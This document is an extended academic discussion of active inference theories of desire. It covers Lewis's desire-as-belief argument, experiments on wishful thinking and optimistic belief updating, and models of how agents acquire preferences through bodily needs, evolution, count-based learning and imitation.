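A more recent derivation, by de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, gets expected free energy out of ordinary variational inference by adding factors to the model. They begin with a generative model of observations, states, parameters and plans, and add a *preference prior*, a distribution over the future states that the agent wants. With this factor alone, the agent would pursue its preferred states without any drive to seek information. They therefore add three *epistemic priors*:

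- The prior on plans favours those that leave many future states open. Together with the preference prior, it produces the risk term.
- The prior on states favours those that give clear observations, which produces the ambiguity term.
- The prior on pairs of states and observations favours those that would teach the agent about its own model, which produces the novelty term.

The variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term, so one procedure now handles both perception and planning. The theory had previously needed a second objective for choice, which was awkward because variational free energy was supposed to explain everything.

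The theorem does much less to remove desire, because the preference prior is an extra input that someone has to supply alongside the generative model. The epistemic priors are also priors in an odd sense. A prior normally gives the agent's view before inference, but each of these depends on the distributions that inference produces, so it changes as inference proceeds. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that implementing and updating these priors isn't straightforward, and their paper reports no simulations.

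### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis gave the reduction of desire to belief a precise test in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and returned to it in 1996. He argued that standard decision theory conflicts with the view that to desire something is to believe that it would be good.

Suppose a woman is wondering whether she will help her neighbour move house. She gives a probability of 0.5 to "I will help" and 0.5 to "helping would be good", and treats the two as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 0.25.

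1. If desires are beliefs about what is good, the strength of her desire to help, on a scale from 0 to 1, must always equal the probability she gives to "helping would be good". At the start, both are 0.5.
2. Decision theory calculates the value of an act by averaging over the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. Evidence that only rules out cases in which she doesn't help therefore leaves the value of helping unchanged.
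3. A friend who knows the facts tells her that at least one of the two statements is true. This rules out only the combination in which she doesn't help and helping wouldn't be good.
4. The three remaining combinations now have a probability of one third each. Helping would be good in two of them, so her belief that it would be good rises to two thirds.
5. Her desire to help should therefore be two thirds if it is a belief, but the value of helping is still 0.5.

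The same conflict arises for almost any starting probabilities. It disappears if one equates her desire with the probability that helping would be good *given that she helps*, as Huw Price proposed in 1989, because that probability stays at 0.5. Some decision theorists also reject the argument's way of calculating value.

The result threatens a theory in which the strength of a desire equals a probability that the agent revises by Bayes' rule. Optimistic priors are an extreme case, since the prediction that expresses the woman's desire would be "I am helping". When she learns that she is helping, the probability of that prediction becomes 1, but learning it shouldn't change the value of helping. That value must then have been 1 already, so she could desire only what she was already certain of. The theory avoids this conclusion by exempting goal-predictions from Bayes' rule, and Klein's dilemma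 starts from that exemption.

Agents with separate preferences, C, are less vulnerable to Lewis's argument. They value a plan by combining C with a forecast of its outcomes, and that value isn't the probability of any statement about the world. Evidence changes the forecast but not C, so two agents with identical A and B matrices can have opposite preferences. The problem returns if agents learn C by counting observed outcomes, as in Sajid's proposal, or if the claim that belief replaces value is taken literally. Even then, Lewis's argument doesn't apply exactly, because he defines value as an average over outcomes, while expected free energy also rewards information.

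### Wanting without liking, and compulsion without belief

Yon and colleagues also argue that some experiences in addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder are hard to explain without distinguishing belief-like from desire-like mechanisms. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Studies of addiction attribute this to separate mechanisms for "liking" (how pleasant they expect the drug to be) and "wanting" (how strongly they are driven to take it). In obsessive-compulsive disorder, people feel strong urges to perform acts that they believe have no effect. For example, someone may go back to check a door for the tenth time even though they know it was locked the ninth time.

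These cases are strong evidence against the view that the mind has only one kind of expectation, since people would then stop wanting anything they expected to be worthless. They are weaker evidence against the idea that desires are predictions. Yon and colleagues describe "wanting" as an expectation about one's own future actions and "liking" as an expectation about pleasantness. A person could therefore predict with great precision that they will take the drug and also predict, correctly, that they won't enjoy it. A theory of optimistic priors can allow this, but it has to explain why the prediction of taking the drug is so precise.

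The cases don't fit the simplest Humean account either. It implies that someone who wants pleasure and believes the drug won't provide it will leave the drug alone. A Humean has to add that the person wants the drug itself, however it feels, and that the checker wants to check. In an agent that scores plans, the modeller could represent the craving by giving "drug taken" a high probability in C, or by giving the plan to take it a strong weight in E, the part of the model that holds habits. A habit favours a plan regardless of its consequences, which seems to suit checking better, since the checker forecasts correctly and wants only what most people want, a safe house. The two conditions may therefore require a distinction between forecasts, preferences and habits, which adds a third category to Hume's beliefs and desires.

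Yon and colleagues mention the findings only briefly, and a description of symptoms isn't enough to decide between these models. A better test would change what people expect a drug to feel like and measure whether their craving changes too. If their craving did change, the case for separate mechanisms would be weaker.

The versions of the theory would fail in different ways:

| Version | What it reduces | What it keeps | What would count against it |
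|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic priors | Desires, to very precise predictions | One kind of state, with precision to mark out goals | People who accurately perceive the very condition they are acting to change, at the level where the goal operates |
| Expected free energy with a separate C, as Junker and colleagues read it | Reward-seeking and curiosity, to one score for plans | Preferences that change independently of forecasts | Evidence that how much people want an outcome always follows how often they have met it |
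| Expected free energy with C learned by counting | Desires, to a record of past outcomes | A separate matrix, without a separate rule for changing it | People who meet an outcome constantly and go on wanting another |
| Generalised free energy (Parr and Friston) | Perception and planning, to one objective | Preferences as a separate factor in the model | People who pursue a goal while forecasting their chances no more favourably than the evidence warrants |
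| Planning as variational inference (de Vries and colleagues) | Planning, to inference in an enlarged model | A preference prior that someone has to supply | Simulated agents that follow the scheme and fail to seek information they need |
| The free energy principle, read as a description | Nothing inside the system | Whatever states the system has | No observation of a particular person's motives, since any persisting system fits |

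## Evidence from optimism and wishful thinking

If a desire is a kind of prediction, wanting something should make a person expect it. Psychologists have looked for this effect, which they call *wishful thinking* or *desirability bias*, since the early 1950s, long before active inference existed.

The versions of the theory predict different results for these experiments. Suppose a football supporter wants her team to win a match, and the bookmakers give it a 30% chance. On the desert landscape view, her hope and her expectation are the same state, so her own estimate should be above 30%, and higher the more she cares. If her preferences are instead held in a separate C matrix, she can give a win 0.9 in C and 0.3 in her forecast, and the first number does not affect the second. Explaining any wishful thinking she shows would then require a further mechanism by which her preferences influence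 her forecast.

The tests use outcomes that people can't influence because, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to raise her estimate of her chances. A defender of optimistic priors might object that only predictions the agent can make true were supposed to work as goals, so hopes about a football match fall outside the theory. That is a fair defence of the account of movement, but it gives up the claim that desires and predictions don't differ in any essential way, because a football supporter wants her team to win even though she can't influence the result.

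### Guesses and probabilities

In the standard experiment, from 1951, Marks showed children packs of cards and told them what share were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a child a point with some packs and lost them a point with others. Before each draw, she asked the children what they really expected. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

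Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, they predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it meant winning points and 48% of the time when it meant losing them. The *odds ratio* is 1.7 (61/39 divided by 48/52), where 1 would mean that the points made no difference to their predictions.

Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that the players had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wished. Later experimenters stressed accuracy or paid players for it, but the result barely changed. When half the cards are marked, though, such incentives have little effect, because either answer is equally likely to be right.

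In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu reported four experiments in which people judged the probability that a random draw from a display or a jar would produce a certain colour. Some colours were worth money, and the most accurate judge won a prize. In the first two experiments, the money had no reliable effect on the judgments. In the other two, people gave the profitable colour a slightly lower probability, if anything.

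Krizan and Windschitl found the same split when they pooled the experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was. The table gives their averages, with 95% confidence intervals. The effect size *g* is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome and question | Samples | People | Average effect of desirability |
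|---|---|---|---|
| Chance event: will it happen? | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Chance event: how likely is it? | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contest or other real event: how likely is it? | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

On the scale used in the first row, the second row's result is an odds ratio of 1.01. People who want a card to come up are more likely to predict that it will, but they don't judge it to be more probable.

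Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, explain this as *biased guessing*. Someone who must predict one of two outcomes, with no good reason to choose either, will name the pleasant one. The paper reports that the effect on card predictions survived when a computer replaced the experimenter to remove unintended hints. When the same rewards were attached to the answers of trivia questions, the effect nearly vanished, and it began to return only when the questions were so hard that both answers looked equally plausible. If desire distorted how people weigh evidence, the effect should have appeared on easier trivia questions too. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, found further support for biased guessing in five experiments.

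The null result for probabilities is weaker than it looks, though, because someone who knows that half the cards are marked can simply answer "50%", even if desire did affect their expectations. One chance experiment was also an exception, and it is some evidence against a strict separation of belief and desire. Researchers offered people a hamburger for picking the one winning card out of ten, and made half of them hungry first. The hungry people were more confident of picking it (g = 0.40). Active inference assigns innate, precise predictions to bodily needs like hunger, so this is where one would expect desire to affect belief. But this is a single study, and people's confidence in their own pick may include a feeling of skill.

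### Contests, elections and real risks

People can't calculate the odds of a contest or an election as they can with a deck of cards, so desire has more room to affect their forecasts. Supporters expect their own side to do well. In 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted he would win the presidency, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover would. But supporters of different candidates also read different newspapers, and some people come to like a candidate because he seems likely to win. To show that desire causes the expectation, an experimenter has to assign which side people want to win.

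Bar-Hillel and Budescu tested three times whether giving people a reason to want an outcome made them think it more likely. Asking people to imagine that they owned shares in one of two competing firms had no effect on their estimates of that firm's chances. Promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side won slightly raised their estimates of that side's chances (g = 0.15). The same promise had no effect on forecasts of movements in the Dow Jones index, though in that experiment people were also offered $20 for accuracy.

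Other researchers used small competitions. In a darts contest between arbitrarily assigned teams, members of each team rated its players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a dot-counting contest, people who stood to win $15 if a certain competitor won were more optimistic about that competitor only after seeing the result of one round. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran, people overrated their teammate's chances in easy categories and underrated them in hard ones, although they wanted the teammate to win both. Wishing can't explain that pessimism. People seem to have considered how difficult the questions were for their teammate and forgotten that they were equally difficult for the opponent.

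Optimism, where it exists, doesn't seem to fade with experience. According to the abstract that Bownds (2011) reproduces, Massey (2011) found football fans as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks. Their optimism tracked how much they wanted each result, even with many other factors controlled. This could happen if the optimism were a prediction that resists correction, but also if fans understood the odds better each week and kept adding a few points to their forecasts out of loyalty.

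*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) reports an unsuccessful search for a motivational bias toward optimism. The usual evidence is that people rate their own risk of illness or accident below the average person's, but researchers can't control what each person knows about their own risk. One of the studies therefore gave people all the information relevant to their estimates, while making it as easy as possible for their desires to affect how they interpreted it.

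### Good news and bad news

Desire could also affect how people learn. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan introduced a task in which people estimate their risk of a misfortune such as cancer, see how common it is among people like them, and estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. If people consistently learn more from good news, they can stay optimistic despite a great deal of contrary evidence.

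Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern even in people who reason perfectly. One problem is that it can classify good news as bad. For example, a woman who doesn't smoke believes that 40% of people get a certain disease and puts her own risk at 20%. She then learns that the true figure is 30%. The experimenter records this as bad news because 30 is more than 20, but it is good news for her because the disease is rarer than she thought. She had put her odds at 0.375 times the average person's, and applying the same ratio to the new figure lowers her risk to about 14%. The experimenter therefore records that she lowered her estimate after bad news.

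They also pointed out that most studies had asked only about misfortunes, where good news always means a lower number, so any tendency to respond more to lower numbers would look like optimism. Asking about welcome events separates this tendency from optimism, because good news then means a higher number.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied to their critics with three tests. They reported optimistic updating for both welcome and unwelcome events, and argued that the critics' own methods were flawed. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014) had already dealt with part of the classification problem. It found that people rated information as more desirable as the gap between the true figure and their estimate grew, to a similar degree whether they were estimating their own risk (an average correlation of 0.50) or the average person's (0.55).

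A more direct answer is to calculate what each person should have concluded. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) did this for 27 people, who moved their estimates about 1.1 points further after good news than after bad. Simulated Bayesian reasoners with the same information moved about 0.9 points further after bad news, so people's bias towards good news was about 2 points relative to that benchmark. People also moved too little in both directions, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad. Their general reluctance to change their minds was therefore larger than their bias towards good news.

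Other replications mostly support a small effect:

- Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, a team that included Shah, found it in healthy people asked about misfortunes and not in people with depression. Their results for welcome events were inconclusive.
- Some critics reported in 2022 that people updated unequally even about neutral events, where there is nothing to be optimistic about. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) describes a failure to replicate this, which removes one reason for calling the effect an artefact.
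- In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025), 604 people updated more after good news, with a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. About 47% leaned towards good news, 33% towards bad and 20% neither way.

The last result is the most informative about the size of the bias. It comes from by far the largest of these samples, and a third of participants showed the opposite bias.

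### What people want against what they expect

Good news about oneself usually confirms what one already believes, so what looks like an effect of desire could be a preference for familiar conclusions. The two explanations can be told apart in people who want one outcome but expect another. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, found such people before the 2016 US presidential election, when many who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to win.

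Researchers recruited 900 Americans online and analysed data from 811, about half of whom expected their preferred candidate to win. Each person used a slider to rate their confidence about who would win, before and after reading a randomly assigned summary of polls that favoured one candidate. People moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. Whether the polls favoured that candidate accounted for about 4% of the variation in how far people moved.

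Polls that agreed with people's expectations changed their beliefs less than polls that disagreed, the opposite of confirmation bias. Much of this was a ceiling effect, since someone already certain that Clinton will win can't become more certain. Among the 370 people who started out less certain, this difference nearly disappeared, but the effect of desire remained. The typical person in that group moved 3.1 points towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones, on a scale with 50 points on either side of the middle.

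Participants here reported their confidence and never had to pick an outcome at random, so biased guessing is a poor explanation for the shift, which is only a couple of points. The study also shows how easily people can want one outcome and expect another, since 314 participants wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers chose the sample so that half of it would want one candidate and expect the other.

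### Choosing what to look at

People can also protect a hope by controlling what evidence they see, even if they draw sensible conclusions from it. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019), 84 people watched a stream of televisions and telephones and decided whether they were visiting a television factory or a telephone factory, while hoping for one of the two. They chose the factory they hoped for 53.7% of the time, more often than they had actually visited it. They also chose it after seeing fewer items and weaker evidence than when they chose the other factory. So they set a lower standard for the answer they wanted, which would not show up in a final probability judgement.

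A preference for confirming evidence need not involve a wish. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) derives one from active inference. Its agent chooses the observation it expects to be most informative about two hypotheses. The derivation represents observations by matrices whose order of multiplication matters, as in quantum theory. The most informative observation then favours the hypothesis the agent already leans towards, and choosing it also minimises the chance of error. If this holds for people, a voter who reads only friendly newspapers may be searching efficiently, and her reading habits would be weak evidence about whether her desires affect her beliefs. However, the result depends on the unusual representation, so applying it to people requires a separate reason to think that their minds work that way.

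### Optimism from an agent's own plans

Active inference has its own explanations of optimism. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston and colleagues derived one from an agent's beliefs about what it is going to do. An agent that expects to reach its goal can infer that it is probably in a situation from which the goal is reachable. In the paper's update rule, the agent's belief in each state *s* satisfies

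log Q(s) = log P(o | s) + log P(s) + γ V(s) + constant

The first two terms are ordinary inference from the current observation and from the agent's prediction based on the previous state. In the third term, V(s) is the average value of the agent's plans if it is in state *s*, and is higher when those plans end closer to what it wants. The precision γ is the agent's confidence in its plans.

Suppose someone walking to a shop thinks it is equally likely to be open or closed. If "open" has a value 0.4 higher than "closed", a precision of 1 raises the probability of "open" from 50% to 60%. A precision of 4 raises it to 83%, and a precision of 8, the upper limit in the paper's simulations, raises it to 96%. The effect shrinks when the evidence is clear. If a sign on the corner makes "closed" 99 times as likely as "open", a precision of 4 raises the probability of "open" only from 1% to 5%.

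Precision rises when a goal is within reach, so the theory predicts more optimism about attainable goals than about remote ones. Friston and colleagues speculate that an agent with no precision would see the world accurately but have no reason to choose one action over another, which they compare to Parkinson's disease. They also speculate that too much precision would cause false perceptions, which they compare to schizophrenia.

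As written, the rule also predicts wishful thinking about cards. A state in which the winning card is on top of the pack has a high value whatever the player does, so the player should judge it more probable, but the experiments found no such bias. The rule leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities of the plans add up to one within each state. If every plan is equally good in a given state, restoring the constant cancels that state's value exactly, so the player has no reason to favour the winning card. The corrected agent is optimistic only where its choices matter, which fits the results for probabilities. It does not fit the voters in the election study, who had almost no influence on the result and still gave welcome polls more weight.

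Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, accept that any active inference agent is optimistic in a generic sense, because it assumes that its best plan will deliver what it prefers. But they want to explain a more specific optimism, the belief that good outcomes are likely. They model it by giving their agent an extra hidden state, which can be "optimistic" or "pessimistic". In the optimistic state, the agent's A matrix ties good outcomes more tightly to their causes, so good news changes its beliefs more than bad news does.

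In the first of three simulations, 200 agents began with a 0.8 probability of being in the optimistic state and went through an artificial childhood. Those that met more unpleasant events ended up less optimistic. In the second, the agents did a version of Sharot's task. Agents with a probability of 0.9 resembled 14 healthy people from an earlier experiment, and agents with a probability of 0.5 resembled 15 people with depression. The third was a gambling game in which agents could safely choose not to play. The most pessimistic agent gave up gambling after a few trials and made a loss, and the agent with a probability of 0.7 won the most.

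The match with human data is less impressive than it sounds, because Fisher and colleagues tried a range of values for the A matrix and kept those that best reproduced the earlier findings. The structure of the model matters more. All the gamblers had the same C matrix, so agents with identical preferences differed in how much they expected to win. Optimism is then a mistaken belief about the world, as a Humean would say. But nothing in the model makes the optimism follow the preferences. The modellers decided which outcomes count as good and built that into A, so an agent that came to prefer losses would still expect wins.

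### Paying to change one's mind

Another proposal gives agents preferences about their own beliefs. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, extend the C matrix to cover what the agent believes as well as what it observes. Their reasons are that a belief can comfort people or keep them in good standing with a group, and that changing it takes effort. Their agent chooses the belief *q* that maximises

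U(q) + α E<sub>q</sub>[log P(o | s)] − λ D<sub>KL</sub>[q ‖ P(s)]

U is how much the agent likes holding the belief, α is how much it cares about explaining the evidence, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from its prior. If U is constant and α and λ both equal 1, the best belief is the one Bayes' rule gives.

If the pleasure an agent gets from believing in a state is proportional to the probability it assigns to that state, its new belief is proportional to P(s) × P(o | s)<sup>α/λ</sup> × exp(u(s)/λ), where u(s) is the pleasure of being sure of the state. Suppose there are two states, the welcome one starts at 50%, u is 1 for that state and 0 for the other, and the news favours one of them by 3 to 1.

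| Agent | After good news | After bad news | After uninformative news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, no preference | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| α = 1, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| α = 5, λ = 5 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| α = 1, λ = 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The last agent updates less than Bayes' rule requires after both good and bad news, and the shortfall is larger after bad news. The 27 people in the 2017 comparison showed the same pattern. The last column gives a reason to doubt the model, because the agent becomes more hopeful after news that contains no information. If such news were repeated, the agent would become nearly certain of the outcome it wants. People don't generally become certain by reading irrelevant bulletins, so the model needs some limit on how often the wish can affect the agent's beliefs.

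In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents with the same prior and the same evidence but opposite preferences ended up with very different beliefs when α or λ was low, and more similar beliefs as either rose. They also let an agent choose between pieces of evidence. When the welcome evidence required a larger change of belief than the unwelcome evidence, the agent chose the welcome evidence at low values of λ and the unwelcome evidence once λ penalized belief change heavily enough. They haven't tested the model on people, and they call for experiments that would.

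The formula also shows why we can't tell from an agent's beliefs alone which version of the theory is right. Multiplying by exp(u/λ) has the same effect as receiving an extra piece of evidence for the welcome state. An agent whose desires affect its beliefs would therefore arrive at the same numbers as an agent that has no separate desires but reapplies an optimistic prior at every update.

### Which versions survive

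The data are consistent with desire having a small effect on belief that depends on the question. Wanting an outcome clearly makes people more likely to name it when they have to guess, but barely changes the probability they assign to a chance event. In contests, it raises the chances they give by about a fifth of a standard deviation. When people learn, they favour welcome evidence by a few points at most. If hope and forecast were one state, probabilities should shift at least as much as guesses do, and the desert landscape view has trouble explaining why they don't. Its defenders could say that hopes about cards have very low precision. But people want the money enough to change their guesses, so the theory would need to explain why the same hope barely changes their probabilities.

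A separate C matrix explains most of the card results easily, because the player forecasts 50%, prefers to win, and has to answer. But saying "marked" doesn't make a marked card more likely, so the modeller must also assume that people like to say pleasant things. To explain the unequal effect of good and bad news, the modeller must add a mechanism such as Fisher's or Hyland and Albarracin's, and the evidence doesn't yet favour either.

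In some versions of active inference, agents learn their preferences by counting what they observe. These versions predict that expectations also influence desires. The 1932 election figures are compatible with this, but experiments that create a desire by attaching money to an outcome can't detect such an influence.

Optimistic priors and generalised free energy are hardest to test with this literature, because both link optimism to what the agent can bring about. Researchers have varied control only by letting some players pick their own card from the pack while the experimenter picked for others. In two of three such experiments by Budescu and Bruderman, this made no difference to predictions, but picking a card gives a player no real control over what it is. A better test would keep the prize the same, give some people real influence over the outcome, tell everyone exactly how much that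 influence changes the odds, and check whether those who have it raise their estimates by more than that.

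## Where an agent's preferred outcomes come from

In the maze and lunch examples, a modeller wrote the numbers in C by hand. Animals have no modeller, so a theory of desire has to explain how they come to prefer some outcomes to others. Researchers have looked for the source of these preferences in the body's needs, natural selection, the animal's own experience and the example of others. Much of this work is at an early stage. In December 2025, *Prior preferences in active inference agents* still left to future research how agents learn preferences in different environments.

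### Set points and changing needs

The body's needs are the easiest case, because physiology supplies the target. Suppose the entries for body temperature in a person's C form a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree. The log preference then falls with the square of the distance from 37°C. It is 0.5 below its peak at 36.5°C, 2 below at 36°C and 8 below at 35°C. The width of the curve sets the range the person tolerates, and doubling it would cut each of these penalties to a quarter.

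With a preference of this shape, a need can become more urgent while C stays the same. A coat that warms someone by one degree raises log preference by 2 units at 36°C and by 6 units at 35°C, and only the person's belief about their temperature differs between the two cases.

Modellers often specify preferences for food and water rather than for the bodily states they restore. A fixed preference for water over food would mislead a hungry animal that had just drunk, so the strengths of these preferences have to change with need. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) compared a rule for changing the preferences with an alternative in which the animal senses its most urgent need more precisely.

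The simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid with one food tile and one water tile. Its food and water reserves have a maximum of 10 and fall by one each step. Drinking puts the animal under water, where its oxygen falls by two per step, and its oxygen recovers by one per step on land. The animal dies if its food, water or oxygen crosses its lethal limit. It has only noisy information about its reserves, and it plans three steps ahead.

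Under the preference rule, the scores for food and water in C are each 15 minus the reserve the animal believes it has. If it believes its food reserve is 8 and its water reserve is 3, food scores 7 and water scores 12. After the softmax, C makes water about 150 times as probable as food. Under the precision rule, the sense that monitors the most urgent need is right 90% of the time, and the other two senses are each right 52.5% of the time. In the baseline, each sense is right 65% of the time. The table shows how much of a 120-step episode the animal survived, averaged over eleven maps.

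| Version | Share of the episode survived | 95% interval for the gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | |
| Preferences change with need | 0.67 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Senses sharpen with need | 0.83 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

Changing the preferences alone gave no reliable benefit on these maps. It seemed to help on the five maps where the baseline animal did worst and to hurt on the other six, so the researchers tested for this pattern on 72 new maps. On the 24 hardest, the effect was close to zero (−0.008). The largest gains came on the easiest maps, the reverse of what the first results suggested. Averaged over all 72 maps, changing preferences raised survival by 0.08, and the two methods together added more than the sum of their separate effects.

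The comparison is slightly unfair to the preference rule, which can't target oxygen directly because the animal recovers oxygen simply by being on land and there is no oxygen tile for it to prefer. The precision rule can target oxygen directly. Grimbly and colleagues also found that changing preferences kept the most endangered reserve further from its limit than changing precision did, so the animal experienced fewer levels of need and learned less about the others. An animal's preferences (C) therefore affect what it learns, even though they play no part in the learning rule.

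The simulation explains why an animal wants water now and food later, but not why it wants either, because the researchers wrote the rule that produces a high score when a reserve is empty.

### Preferences from natural selection

Evolution is the obvious source of such a rule. In *Why Depressed Mood is Adaptive*, Constant, Hesp and colleagues (2021) use the term *adaptive priors* for priors that natural selection has shaped and that the brain comes to encode as the individual develops. Adaptive priors arise from *evolutionary priors* and *empirical priors*. Evolutionary priors, such as a preference for energy-rich food, are present from the start and guide what the animal learns. Empirical priors, such as knowledge of where food grows, come from experience.

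In one simulation, the agent's preferences over outcomes (C) are an evolutionary prior and stay fixed while it learns about its surroundings. Every day for 64 days, a student can visit Rudolph, a reliable friend who is not much fun, or Caroline, who is popular but often busy. She can also check social media first to see whether Caroline is free. On day 28, Rudolph starts rejecting her every time, and her chance of a good meeting with Caroline on one of Caroline's good days drops from 75% to 25%. The student's A matrix, which encodes the outcomes she expects in each state, becomes pessimistic, and two weeks later she settles on a plan that involves seeing neither friend. She values company as much as before but no longer expects to get it. She recovers if both friends become more dependable from day 30, but in these simulations she did not recover if the change came later.

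This is a plausible account of social withdrawal, and it works because rejection changes the student's forecasts and leaves C alone. But the modellers chose C. To show that evolution would supply it, the theory needs a route from "creatures like this survive in these states" to "this creature expects these states". Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, offer one:

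1. A living thing keeps itself within a small range of states, so the distribution of its states has low entropy.
2. Under an *ergodic* assumption, the share of time it spends in each state over the long run matches the probability of that state. The entropy of its observations then equals its average surprise.
3. It can therefore keep that entropy low by keeping surprise low at each moment, which means seeking observations that its model makes probable.
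4. The value of an observation is the logarithm of that probability. Natural selection may choose between models much as a statistician does, by how well they account for the evidence.

Low entropy doesn't determine which states a creature should seek. For example, a corpse in a cellar keeps a steadier temperature than a living person. An argument from low entropy leads to 37°C only if it starts with a model that already favours 37°C, so it assumes the preference it was meant to explain. The ergodic assumption also fits poorly with animals that grow, age and die, since they never return to their early states.

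A more serious problem is that the states a species usually occupies can differ from the ones selection favours. A Pacific salmon spends most of its life at sea, then swims up a river, spawns and dies. A salmon that preferred the places where salmon usually are would stay in the ocean and leave no offspring. Expecting the sea at one age and the river at another would fit the life cycle, but the river is part of that cycle because salmon reproduce there, even though they would survive longer at sea. Human tastes raise the same problem. Honey and ripe fruit were probably occasional finds for our ancestors, so a C that recorded their diet would give sweetness a low probability. Yet people strongly like sweetness, plausibly because sweet food was scarce and worth some trouble to get.

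Natural selection explains the content of C, the agent's prior preferences, quite well. Creatures whose preferences led them to leave more offspring passed those preferences on, so most creatures alive today have preferences that helped their ancestors reproduce. But this would explain the content of a desire or a reward function equally well, so it gives no reason to think that C is a forecast.

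### Learning preferences by counting

Selection can't have given anyone a preference for a particular football team, so some preferences must come from experience. The rule in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) is simple. The agent keeps a count for every outcome and updates it after each observation:

new count = old count + α × (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not)

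Here α is a learning rate. The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To get C, the agent divides each count by the total. The starting counts and the learning rate stay fixed, while the current counts grow with experience. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a starting count of 1, and α is 1. After the agent observes the first outcome four times, C is 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The paper compares this process to Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons that are active together become stronger.

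Sajid and colleagues had already tried learning of this kind in FrozenLake, a standard test problem. Their version is a 3 × 3 grid of ice with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another, and the agent can't leave either square once it gets there. An agent with fixed preferences, whose C made the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole, scored 99.9 out of 100 on average. An agent with flat preferences that it couldn't change reached the Frisbee half the time.

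They then started the agent with flat preferences and let it learn. When it could learn only about the lake, it explored efficiently and took new routes in later episodes. When it could learn only its preferences, it came to seek whichever outcome it kept encountering. In some runs this was the Frisbee, but in others the agent fell into the hole first, kept falling in, and learned to prefer holes. An agent that learned both explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

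Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They accept that a game designer would disapprove, but they count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent pattern of behaviour and maintains it. They also suggest that learned preferences support an agent's viability, because they are for outcomes the agent can achieve. The simulation can't support this suggestion, because falling into a hole has no effect on the agent's body, whereas an agent on a real lake could easily reach a hole but would struggle to survive the fall.

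A simplified version of the lake shows how much depends on luck. Suppose the agent has two plans, one certain to end in the hole and one certain to reach the Frisbee. Ignoring anything the agent might learn about the lake, the expected free energy of each plan is minus the log preference for its outcome. With a precision γ of 1, the softmax makes the probability of each plan proportional to its outcome's count. If both counts start at 1, the agent is equally likely to choose either plan. After one fall the counts are 2 and 1, so it falls again with probability 2/3. After two falls, that probability is 3/4.

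Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour eventually settles down, but if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Two identical agents on identical lakes could therefore each end up with any mixture of tastes. If γ is 2, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the counts, so after its first fall the agent falls again with probability 4/5. It is certain to settle eventually on one of the two outcomes and choose it every time.

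An agent can learn what to pursue while its preferences, C, stay the same. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common method in which the agent prefers to observe a reward and learns which states produce it by adding to the counts in A. Someone who likes good coffee and moves to a new city can learn which café serves it without any change in taste. The method fails if the agent is wrong about where it is, because it then attributes the good coffee to the wrong café. Much of what people call developing a liking for a place could be this kind of learning.

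### Learning from someone else's example

An agent can also get its preferences from a teacher. In 2009, Friston and colleagues taught an agent to solve the mountain car problem, in which the car needs a run-up. According to Junker and colleagues, the agent first experienced the correct sequence of movements in a controlled environment where it could not act. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, it was allowed to act, and it made its observations match its expectations.

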